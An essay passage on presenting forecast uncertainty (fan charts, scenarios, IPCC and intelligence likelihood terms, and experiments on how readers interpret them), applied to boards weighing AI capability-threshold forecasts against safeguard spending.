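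Taylor also criticised the Bank's recent forecasts. Inflation had repeatedly come in below its projections between February 2025 and February 2026, and he blamed this partly on conditioning the forecast on market interest rates, which have been poor predictors of actual rates. The distortions then built up as the Bank made small updates to old forecasts. He conceded Bernanke's complaint that the fan had mixed a statistical record with ad hoc judgement, but he wanted to repair the fan's inputs, while Bernanke wanted to abolish the fan.

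### What 25 central banks publish

More central banks now publish scenarios, and most still publish fan charts. The BIS researchers reviewed the published reports of 25 central banks for 2006, 2012, 2019 and 2025. In 2025, almost 75% published fan charts, nearly 70% discussed specific risks in words and around 45% published scenarios. At a minimum, close to a fifth must have published both fan charts and scenarios. Only about 25% used scenarios before the pandemic, while the use of fan charts has fallen only slightly since 2019. Some banks now give the fan chart less prominence. Norway's central bank, for example, opens its report with point forecasts and keeps the fan charts for a later discussion of past errors.

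The researchers' most important criticism of fan charts is that they represent two distinct futures poorly. In 2020, a vaccine might or might not have arrived in time, and a forecast halfway between the two outcomes would have been a poor guide to either. Similarly, suppose a new training method has an even chance of working. If it works, a model will cross a capability threshold in about 6 months, and if it fails, in about 24. The mean time to the threshold is 15 months. A smooth fan centred on the mean would be darkest there, even though none of the forecasters expects the crossing to happen then.

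This is a limitation of the curve central banks normally use, which has one peak. Britton and colleagues foresaw the problem in 1998 and suggested using a curve with two peaks when two outcomes were nearly equally likely. The resulting fan chart would have two dark bands with a paler gap between them. For a board, it would probably be simpler to describe the two cases and give the probability of each.

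Large shocks cause a different problem, because the width of the fan depends on whether the model includes them. When the BIS researchers included the pandemic in a model of economic growth, the fan became much wider, because the model implied that swings as extreme as those of 2020 might well recur. Leaving the pandemic out produced a narrower fan, which would be misleading if another such shock arrived. AI forecasters now have to decide whether to include the jump in the pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic.

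Scenarios have their own weaknesses. A central bank rarely publishes more than one or two at a time, so the risks it picks may draw attention away from others that are just as important. It also has to decide how severe to make them, because a mild scenario adds little to the central forecast and a severe one may look too unlikely to plan for. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* concludes that no single tool suits every situation.

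### Can people read a fan?

Bernanke and Taylor both made arguments about readers without testing any. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper, tested readers in a two-part experiment. The first part compared six ways of showing an inflation forecast. The participants were 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, who included economics PhD students, financial journalists, market participants and central bank staff. They saw charts of invented economies one at a time, in random order, and could earn up to £2.10 on top of a £3 fee by answering correctly.

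The first column of percentages below shows how many members of the public could identify the most likely value. The other two show how many could say how likely inflation was to fall in a given range. All three columns are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Format | Central value, public | Probability, public | Probability, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 80% | under 1% | 0% |
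| Fan chart with 70% and 90% bands | 79% | 50% | 80% |
| Plain range with a 99% chance | 81% | 17% | 6% |
| Dot plot of nine forecasters' estimates | 78% | under 1% | 0% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Speedometer dials | 86% | 42% | 65% |

The differences in the central-value column are not statistically significant. Adding uncertainty to the chart therefore did not noticeably stop people from finding the main number, though this is a common worry about fan charts.

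The point forecast doesn't contain a probability but, worryingly, more than three quarters of the public gave a specific one for both it and the dot plot, when the right answer was that they couldn't tell. When the researchers asked how much uncertainty the point forecast showed, half of the public correctly replied that they couldn't tell, and the other half saw little uncertainty. The experts were much better at noticing that the information was missing.

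AI companies have particular reason to be careful with dot plots. Each dot in the experiment was one forecaster's most likely value, so the spread showed how much the forecasters disagreed, not how wrong they might all be. A company that surveys its researchers about when a threshold will be crossed can easily produce the same kind of chart. If the researchers all rely on the same trend, the dots will be close together, and a director may mistake that for certainty.

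Members of the public had slightly higher combined accuracy scores with the speedometer than with the fan, but they disliked the speedometer. They rated it 3.3 out of 7 for ease of understanding, against 4.1 for the fan and 4.9 for the point forecast. Half of them also failed to read a probability from the fan, even though the text beside it explained the two shades. A presenter who wants directors to know that something has a 15% chance of happening should therefore write "15%" on the page as well as drawing it.

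### What happens after a miss

The second part of the experiment tracked how people's expectations changed when a central bank's forecast proved wrong. Participants saw twelve years of inflation in an invented economy and forecast the next three. They then saw the central bank's forecast, as either a point forecast or a fan, and could revise their own. Next they learned the actual inflation for the first of the three years, which missed the central bank's forecast by a size and direction that the researchers had randomly varied. Finally, participants saw an updated central bank forecast in the same format as before. Everyone did the exercise twice, once with each format, and earned more for accurate answers.

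Before people saw any official forecast, 65% of their forecasts for the final year were within half a percentage point of the central bank's. That share rose to 90% once they saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after that forecast missed, and recovered to 84% after the update. One error therefore undid almost all of the forecast's influence, and the update did not fully restore it.

The fan chart made a difference mainly when the miss was bad. In the table, a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and an "unlucky" miss moved inflation away from the central bank's forecast for the final year.

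| Moment | Average distance from the central bank's forecast, with a fan compared with a point forecast |
|---|---|
| Before any miss | 3 basis points greater |
| After a miss of any kind | 1 smaller, which could be chance |
| After an unlucky miss | 5 smaller |
| After a large unlucky miss | 12 smaller |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | 25 smaller |
| After the updated forecast | No clear difference |

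McMahon and colleagues describe the fan chart as an insurance policy, with a small drawback at the start and a large benefit after a bad error. In their conclusion, the drawback is about 5 basis points and the benefit about 26, a ratio of about five, but their results table has 3 and 25, a ratio of about eight. They also refer to 1,600 participants in some places and 1,600 observations in others. Each person took part twice, so 1,600 observations would mean only about 800 people.

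Averaged over every kind of miss, the fan's benefit was 1 basis point, less than its initial disadvantage, so the argument for it depends on caring most about the worst errors. The size of the largest benefit is also uncertain. It was 25 basis points when each person was compared with themselves, but about 16 in an alternative calculation that did not rely on that comparison. The paper's conclusion describes the effect as persisting after the updated forecast, but the differences at that stage were too small to rule out chance.

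Fans also made people slightly less overconfident. When asked for a range that would "almost certainly" include the true value, between 65% and 75% of participants gave one narrower than the range that had held the middle half of past inflation. Seeing a fan widened people's ranges, on average, by about 5% of the width of that middle-half range. A fan with a 90% band widened them by about 10%, while one with a 70% band had almost no effect. Even with the 90% band, the average range was still too narrow.

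The answer form probably caused some anchoring too. It had a range of 1.4 points already filled in, and many people seem to have left that range unchanged until they saw the official forecast. A board paper with a proposed date already in the budget line could have a similar effect.

### What carries over to capability forecasts

No one in the experiment was a director. Many directors come from finance and might read a fan chart more like the experts than like the public, but most of the experts already knew the chart's subject, inflation, well. The participants also worked alone, whereas directors can ask the forecaster what the shading means. The paper's appendix lists questions about scenarios, but the paper reports no results for them. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer a fan chart to a point forecast, but no evidence about whether a fan chart works better than the scenarios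 the Bank has turned to.

Central bankers want expectations to be "anchored", meaning that the public's expectations stay close to the bank's forecast. Anchoring was a fair measure of success in the experiment because the researchers had calculated the forecast from the same model that generated the data, so the misses were only random shocks. A miss in a capability forecast may instead mean that the trend has broken. Directors who stick with the old forecast because the chart had prepared them for errors would then be making a mistake.

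A fan chart can help directors tell chance variation from a change in trend if its width is right. When a forecast has an 80% interval with equal chances on each side, one result in ten should land above it. Two in a row should land above it only one time in a hundred if the errors are independent, but more often if they share a cause, as successive errors often do. One model above the interval is therefore no great surprise, but after two the board should ask whether the forecasters still believe in the trend.

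The Bank could base the width of its fan charts on ten years of forecast errors, but AI forecasters have a much shorter record. Even the Bank had few fan charts to check for a long time. *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), an article in the Bank's quarterly bulletin, warned that this made it difficult to tell forecasting ability from luck. Suppose a company has ten past forecasts, and its 80% intervals catch only 60% of outcomes in the long run. There is still about a one in six chance that they caught eight or more of the ten, which would make the company's forecasts look very well calibrated.

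With a record that short, most of the interval's width will come from judgement, and Bernanke's complaint applies in full. Forecasters can partly answer it by stating how wide the interval would be based on past errors alone, how much they widened it, and why. If past errors give a lead time of 6 to 10 months and the team shows 4 to 14, directors can then question the extra months instead of assuming the whole range is a statistical result.

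Judgement about a possible break in the trend may belong outside the fan chart's band. If the main uncertainty is whether a particular training method works, a board will learn more from two scenarios with probabilities than from a single wide fan. A fan is better for showing many small uncertainties. A company facing both kinds of uncertainty could show a fan for progress along the current trend and, next to it, a scenario for the break with its probability.

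The forecast also depends on what the board decides, just as the Bank's depends on the interest rate its committee sets. Bernanke wanted scenarios partly so the committee could compare the results of different policies. Directors could ask for the lead time under the proposed computing budget and under a smaller one, with everything else unchanged.

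## The IPCC's fixed vocabulary for likelihood and confidence

Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to explain more of its uncertainty in words. Climate scientists have been trying for more than twenty years to make such wording precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors calibrated language, a fixed list of words that each stand for a stated range of probability. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one for how probable an outcome is and one for how well the evidence supports the finding.

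### Seven terms for likelihood

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets out a likelihood scale for them in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. This scale shares four terms with the IPCC's but gives each a different range.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
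| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC calls an 85% chance "likely" and a 40% chance "about as likely as not". US intelligence analysts call the same chances "very likely" and "unlikely". Anthropic's trustees include people from national security, who may be used to the American scale, so a board paper that uses either scale has to name it.

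The American ranges meet at their edges, but the IPCC's overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain". This is logically consistent, because an event with a 95% chance does have at least a 66% chance. It also suits authors whose evidence supports a lower limit but not an upper one. But the overlap can mislead readers. People who hear that rain is "likely" will usually assume that the forecaster would have said "very likely" if the evidence allowed it, so they take the range to stop at about 90%.

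For safeguards, the overlap at the low end is the bigger problem, because an IPCC author could call both a 30% chance and a 1% chance "unlikely". Suppose a company would lose $300 million if a dangerous capability arrived before a $30 million safeguard was ready. At a 30% chance, the expected loss is $90 million and the safeguard is well worth its cost. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $3 million and the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

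Where the information is good enough, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer to give a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95%, without the likelihood words. They also tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". People use "fifty-fifty" to mean either even odds or that they don't know, so a director who hears it can ask which one the forecaster means.

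### Likely, but with low confidence

IPCC authors first rate their evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high, and use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula converts the ratings into a level, so two teams could choose different levels from the same pair of ratings. Authors also write what the guidance calls a traceable account, which explains in the chapter how they got from the evidence to the finding.

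A confidence level describes the strength of the evidence behind an estimate, not the probability of an event. Suppose one river has flooded in 7 of the 10 springs on record, and another in 70 of 100. On those records alone, each has a 70% chance of flooding next spring, so "likely" fits both. If neither river floods for the next three years, the first record becomes 7 in 13, or 54%, which is "about as likely as not", and the second becomes 70 in 103, or 68%, which is still "likely". The original estimate for the first river was "likely" with low confidence, because a little more evidence was enough to change it. Doubts about the flood gauge would also lower confidence, however long the record.

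Mastrandrea and colleagues want IPCC authors to give the likelihood of an event only when confidence is "high" or "very high", and allow them to leave out the confidence level when they do. A reader who knows this convention will therefore take "likely" on its own to imply that the evidence is good. A company that uses the word without following the convention could easily claim more than it intends.

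Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. In a paper on American intelligence reports, the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) gives two imaginary forecasts of an invasion. It accepts "probably" with moderate confidence, but calls "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical. If a river has flooded in each of the last ten springs, a flood next spring might seem nearly certain, but a river with only an 80% chance of flooding each spring has an 11% chance of producing the same record. A forecaster needs a lot of evidence to justify an extreme probability, so the likelihood and confidence scales are not fully independent.

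American officials have also found that readers confuse the two scales. Senior readers complained about sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level, and in 2013 a deputy director told analysts to put them in separate statements. ODNI made this a rule in 2015. According to NIU, the confusion continued, partly because the same factors (sources, assumptions, information gaps) determine both the probability and the confidence in it. NIU also found that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default. If nearly every forecast has moderate confidence, a director learns almost nothing from the label.

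### Readers pull the terms towards 50%

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues reported in 2009 that Americans misread the IPCC's terms. In 2012 they published a survey of a nationally representative American sample, comparing the words alone, the words with the IPCC's table available, and the words with numbers beside them. According to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), readers' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's range 21% of the time with the words alone, 19% with the table and 30% with the numbers, so having the table available made no useful difference.

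Readers' average best estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", a gap of only 10 points. On the IPCC's scale, the two terms are at least 33 points apart. A board that interpreted the terms as these readers did might make much the same plan for either one.

People's interpretations also varied with their politics and their existing beliefs about climate change. Directors have prior views about AI too, and one who thinks the field is overhyped may take "likely" to mean close to 50%. In the 2012 survey, the printed numbers helped people of every outlook, which is a good reason to use them with a divided board.

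The largest test came in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. It collected almost 11,000 valid responses (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, two for each of four terms, and gave a best estimate and a lower and upper bound for the probability the authors meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have either a link to the table or a numerical range always shown next to the term. In every sample, readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

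| Term | Estimates inside the IPCC's range, with a link to the table | With numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | about 37% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | about 37% |

The numbers roughly doubled the success rate for the two extreme terms, which people misread most, but most answers were still outside the range. This may be partly because the researchers printed only one end of the range, such as "greater than 90%" for "very likely". Wintle and colleagues cite other work in which readers did better with both ends, as in "66–100%".

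Carelessness could explain some of the pull towards the middle. The IPCC's lower limit for "very likely" is 90%, so a reader's estimate can be at most ten points above it but up to ninety below. Random errors alone would therefore pull the average towards the middle. Printing the number should help with both careless errors and misunderstandings.

Budescu recommends that the IPCC print a numerical range every time it uses one of the terms. He also recommends removing the overlaps and redrawing the ranges to match how people normally use the words. His team derived new ranges from the American answers and checked them against the Australian and British ones. About 40% of the estimates fell inside the right range, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions.

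That gain comes from redefining the terms to match how readers already interpret them. If "very likely" is widened to include the lower probabilities most people take it to mean, a scientist who is 99% sure needs another term, and readers also interpret the strongest terms as closer to 50% than intended. A company has less reason than the IPCC to redefine words, since it can print the probability. Budescu also suggests letting authors narrow the default range when they know more, which would suit a board paper better. "Likely", with a default of perhaps 60–85%, could then appear as "likely (65–75%)".

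### A key that half the readers never open

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the American intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and randomly assigned them to one of four formats. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors had in mind.

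The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 points, from 5 to 15, and together span 19, from 1 to 20, so the overlap is 10 divided by 19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
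| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the reader hovers over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Budescu's team had already found that readers opened their table only about one time in eight. In this study, only 47% of the people with a link opened the table at least once, and those who did looked at it for about two of the eight sentences. Similarly, 46% said they had used the pop-up. Among people who used these aids, the overlap rose to 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up, still well below the overlap for the brackets. Most of them probably looked up a term or two and then relied on memory.

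These participants had a clearly marked link and no other task. A director who has a few minutes for the page and would have to turn to a glossary at the back of a long board pack is unlikely to be more diligent. A company that explains its scale in an appendix should assume that many directors will read the words as if no scale existed.

The 66% makes the brackets look slightly more effective than they are, because the task was close to copying. Participants had to say what the authors meant by "likely" with the numerical range printed next to the word, and almost one best estimate in five still fell outside that range. The experiment shows that people take in a number when it is in front of them, but it did not test whether they then make better decisions. More numerate participants kept closer to the official ranges, though the correlation was moderate (0.25).

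Even without a key, readers of the intelligence reports placed 59% of their best estimates inside the official range, compared with 21% in the American climate survey. The intelligence scale is probably closer to ordinary usage, and its ranges are less confusing. But the studies differed in their samples, sentences and subjects, and many people already have strong opinions about climate change.

Forecasters may resist printing numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that printed them from 2004 to 2011, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts objected at first that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the practice, and the head of the trial thought it drew more attention to the judgements. Intelligence officials still argue about whether exact numbers mislead the people who use them, but a range in brackets largely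 avoids that problem.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Of the IPCC's seven main terms, the three for low probabilities are all negative: "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". Negative terms are harder to read. In the test by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". "Unlikely" also had the poorest overlap with its official range.

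A positive phrase makes people think of reasons something might happen, and a negative one makes them think of reasons it might not. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which one group heard that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of working and another that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many people in the first group endorsed the treatment. A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability, so the difference came from the wording.

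This is awkward for capability forecasts, where the early end of the interval often matters most even though its probability is low. "It is unlikely that a model will cross the threshold by July" draws directors' attention to why July is too early, while "There is a small chance (10–20%) that a model will cross the threshold by July" draws it to what would happen if one did. Neither wording is neutral, and a forecaster who always chose the second could fairly be accused of lobbying for the safeguard. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both sides, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. A board page might give "a 15% chance by July, and an 85% chance of later or never".

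Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the outcome would be. Two directors who agree on what "unlikely" means for a delayed product could therefore disagree on what it means for a biological weapon.

### Recasting a claim about AI progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing in AI to an IPCC assessment. World leaders called for the report at a summit in 2023, and it drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its executive summary and its section on capabilities by 2030 use words such as "plausible" and "likely" without a key to their meaning, and give no reason for omitting one.

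The summary calls it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. All three may well be plausible, but a board can't tell from that word whether acceleration has a 5% chance or a 50% chance. Bengio and colleagues are more informative about the state of the evidence. They point out where experts disagree and list the main gaps in what researchers know, which conveys in ordinary sentences much of what a confidence scale would.

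They also report probabilities where somebody has collected them. In one pilot study, forecasters gave the chance that AI progress in the next few years would pack the advances of 2018 to 2024 into just two years, a threefold speed-up. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In the IPCC's manner, the claim might become:

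> AI progress in the next few years is *unlikely* to be three times as fast as in 2018–2024 (*limited evidence, low agreement*).

The IPCC's overlapping ranges are useful here because "unlikely" covers both medians, although only the 8% median would also count as "very unlikely". On the American scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and would fit both. The headline for the same two numbers therefore depends on which scale the author uses.

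A strict IPCC author could not publish even this sentence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report those two facts and leave it there, without a confidence level or a likelihood. That is a reasonable rule for a scientific assessment, which can wait for better evidence. A board that has to decide this quarter whether to pay for a safeguard would lose the only part of the claim that it could weigh against the cost. A version for directors would keep the numbers and say whose they are:

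> There is a small chance that AI progress in the next few years will be three times as fast as in 2018–2024. In a single pilot study, superforecasters put it at 8% and AI forecasting experts at 20%.

The wording matters because "8–20%" would look like an interval, when the two figures are only the middle answers of two groups. Individual forecasts probably varied much more widely. The page should also give the date of the forecasts, which were made before METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

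### When the evidence comes from one company

A company will usually have less evidence than the IPCC. Suppose a board paper contains this forecast: "A model is likely (70%) to cross our threshold for automated research by July. We have low confidence in this estimate." The team behind it has three test results and a survey of 130 staff, about as many as answered Anthropic's productivity survey.

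Agreement is the first part of the IPCC's method to fail when the forecasters all work for one company. The IPCC assesses the work of many research groups with different data and methods, so agreement among them is informative. Employees of one company use the same models, see the same test results and talk to each other, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of r, then n answers carry only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 130 answers are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding another thousand would hardly change that figure.

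Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay anchored to earlier versions. They suggest that team members write down their own assessments before discussion. This would stop a senior researcher's opinion from swaying those assessments, but everyone would still rely on the same three tests.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets a higher standard for agreement. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scientific agreement on one about cyber misuse would require thorough review by third parties such as regulators. By that standard, a forecast that only staff have seen cannot be given an agreement rating. The paper also recommends a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of agreement and a numerical confidence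 level separately. Four ratings may be too many for one board page, but separate entries would at least let directors see when a forecast with strong evidence has not been reviewed.

The confidence level creates a different problem because directors may count the same doubt twice. Suppose the team would put the chance of crossing by July at 90% if it trusted its tests and 50% if it didn't, and it thinks the tests are equally likely to be good or bad. The average is 70%, which already accounts for the doubt about the tests. A director who sees "70%, low confidence" might still lower it to 60% to be safe, and would then plan for a later date than the evidence supports.

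The 70% figure doesn't show how easily it could change, as with the river that had only ten years of records. A forecaster can state that directly, without a confidence word. If an outside evaluator is due to report in March, the team might write that there is a 60% chance the result will raise the estimate to 90% and a 40% chance it will lower it to 40%. The weighted average of the two is today's 70%, as it should be if the team has no reason to expect a move in either direction. ODNI similarly asks analysts to list indicators that would change how uncertain they are.

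A company can use the IPCC's likelihood scale if it prints the number beside each word, but the confidence scale is mostly unhelpful because nearly every internal forecast would get the same low rating. It would be more useful to give directors one sentence on the evidence, another on who outside the company has checked it, and the date and possible effect of the next test, so they can decide whether to wait. Suppose a company needs a safeguard in place by July and the outside result is due in March. If the safeguard takes three months to build, the board can wait for the result, but if it takes six, the board has to decide in January using the 70% estimate.

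## Numbers in intelligence estimates and the charge of false precision

Intelligence analysts brief presidents and ministers, who are mostly generalists, on events with few precedents, such as a country's first nuclear test. A company's forecasters are in a similar position when they tell directors that a model will probably cross a capability threshold by July. American intelligence analysts have argued since the 1950s about whether to put numbers on their judgements, and researchers have tested some of the arguments on military officers and large groups of forecasters.

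### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies reported jointly that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA panel that had worked on the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his colleagues had assumed far lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other panel members, who had agreed to the wording, and that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

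Kent and a colleague set out to match words to odds. They first tried eleven phrases but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. They settled on five: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). These ranges left gaps, so a 15% chance, which could easily be the early end of a lead-time forecast, had no phrase.

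Kent used the word "poets" for colleagues who resisted his approach, one of whom accused him of giving language a bogus precision. He thought their best point was that many readers were poets too, and would not notice a careful choice between "probable" and "almost certain". Both sides could cite the CIA survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which found general agreement on what "probable" meant but a lot of disagreement about most other terms. Kent gave up trying to get his chart printed in every estimate.

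He also described officials demanding figures that nobody could really estimate. His office once had to produce tables on how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The staff worried that someone would separate the tables from the written warnings, so they printed a warning across the tables in red. A lead-time chart copied from a board paper into a slide deck can lose its footnotes in the same way.

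Vague words can mislead decision-makers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how President Kennedy asked the heads of the armed services in 1961 about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

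### Why exact numbers might mislead

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except stronger conviction. In his view both come from gut feeling, and using a number implies precision that does not exist. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, said in 2007 that it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages.

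*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) turned these worries into predictions that an experiment could test. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who read them should be more willing to take risks, give the analyst's opinion more weight, or see less need for further information. If analysts naturally think about uncertainty in words, having to translate it into numbers may also make their forecasts worse.

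The answer to Lowenthal's question depends partly on the decision. In the earlier example, a $30 million safeguard against a $300 million loss is worth buying whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. A board should therefore buy it at either 60% or 70%, and the difference between those estimates does not matter. The difference between 5% and 15% is also ten percentage points, but it reverses the decision.

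### What rounding costs

If the extra digits are arbitrary, removing them should not make forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with US intelligence funding. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers who gave percentages on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader range and measured how much accuracy it lost.

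They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A forecast's expected Brier score has two parts. One comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and the other is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are correct, but someone rounds them to "low", "medium" or "high", with midpoints of about 17%, 50% and 83%. A forecast of 60% becomes 50%, which adds 0.01 to an expected score of 0.24 and makes it about 4% worse. A forecast of 95% becomes 83%, which adds about 0.014 to an expected score of 0.048 and makes it nearly 30% worse.

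The table shows the median loss of accuracy across questions. "Superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Seven ranges, as in the US intelligence scale | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7% | 22% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11% | 30% |
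| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10% | 55% | 142% |

A board paper that says only "likely" or "unlikely" loses much of what the forecasters know, especially when the forecasters are good. But with seven ranges the typical loss for ordinary forecasters was around 1%, so the critics were nearly right that the extra digits add nothing. The stronger argument for printing numbers is that people misread the words. The test left this problem out by assuming that readers take "likely" to mean exactly the middle of its range, whereas readers of the IPCC's terms often chose values far from the middle.

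The researchers also looked for the smallest number of equal ranges that a forecaster could use without a detectable loss. Superforecasters needed about eleven on average, each about 9 percentage points wide. The researchers estimated by regression that an untrained person of average skill working alone needed only about three, and that an hour's training and working in a team together added about one more. Numeracy and education made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for skill. Practice seemed to help, though part of that may be an artefact, since small losses are easier to detect in people who make more forecasts.

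The results for forecasts close to 0% or 100% support the critics. For people who were not superforecasters, rounding these forecasts to the middle of the end range (7% or 93%) slightly improved the median score, though it made the average worse. An engineer's "2% chance by March" therefore deserves more suspicion than their "40% by December".

The average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed. Precision remained valuable across the time horizons in the data, but none was long enough to show whether anyone can tell 40% from 50% two years ahead, and lead times are often that long.

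### Officers who read numbers, and officers who wrote them

For the 2017 experiments, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser recruited 407 national security professionals from two advanced military courses. Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilian officials and foreign officers. Another 3,017 people took part online.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed operation, with the risks given either in words or in percentages. One scenario was a raid to rescue three hostages. In the version with intermediate odds, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be at the site, and if they were, the troops were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

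Among 199 officers and officials who saw only that version, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. These differences are large and in the opposite direction from what the critics feared. The other group, of 208, also saw a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, each in several versions. They reacted to the middling hostage raid in almost the same way as the first group, but across all the scenarios numbers lowered their support by just 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. The online participants were more cautious with numbers overall. No scenario gave consistent evidence that numbers made people more willing to act.

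The researchers leave open why numbers made people cautious. One possibility is that numbers let readers calculate the overall chance of success. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the chance of success is 52%, little better than a coin toss. Readers can't multiply "likely" by "very likely", and those words sound much more promising than 52%.

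Two details limit what a company can conclude from this experiment. Both versions told readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information, so the experiment did not test numbers without that caveat. Acting was also the risky choice in these scenarios, whereas a board deciding whether to pay for a safeguard may face more risk from waiting. If numbers make directors want more information, a precise forecast could delay the safeguard it was meant to justify. A forecaster can reduce that danger by giving the risk of waiting next to the probability, for instance how much the chance that the safeguard comes too late rises if the board decides in April instead of January.

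The second experiment supported the critics. The 208 officers and officials, along with about half of the online participants, judged how likely 35 statements about world affairs were to be true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. After the researchers put both sets of answers on the same scale, the officers who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. Other ways of scoring the phrases reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. People who answered in percentages gave more extreme answers, on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases.

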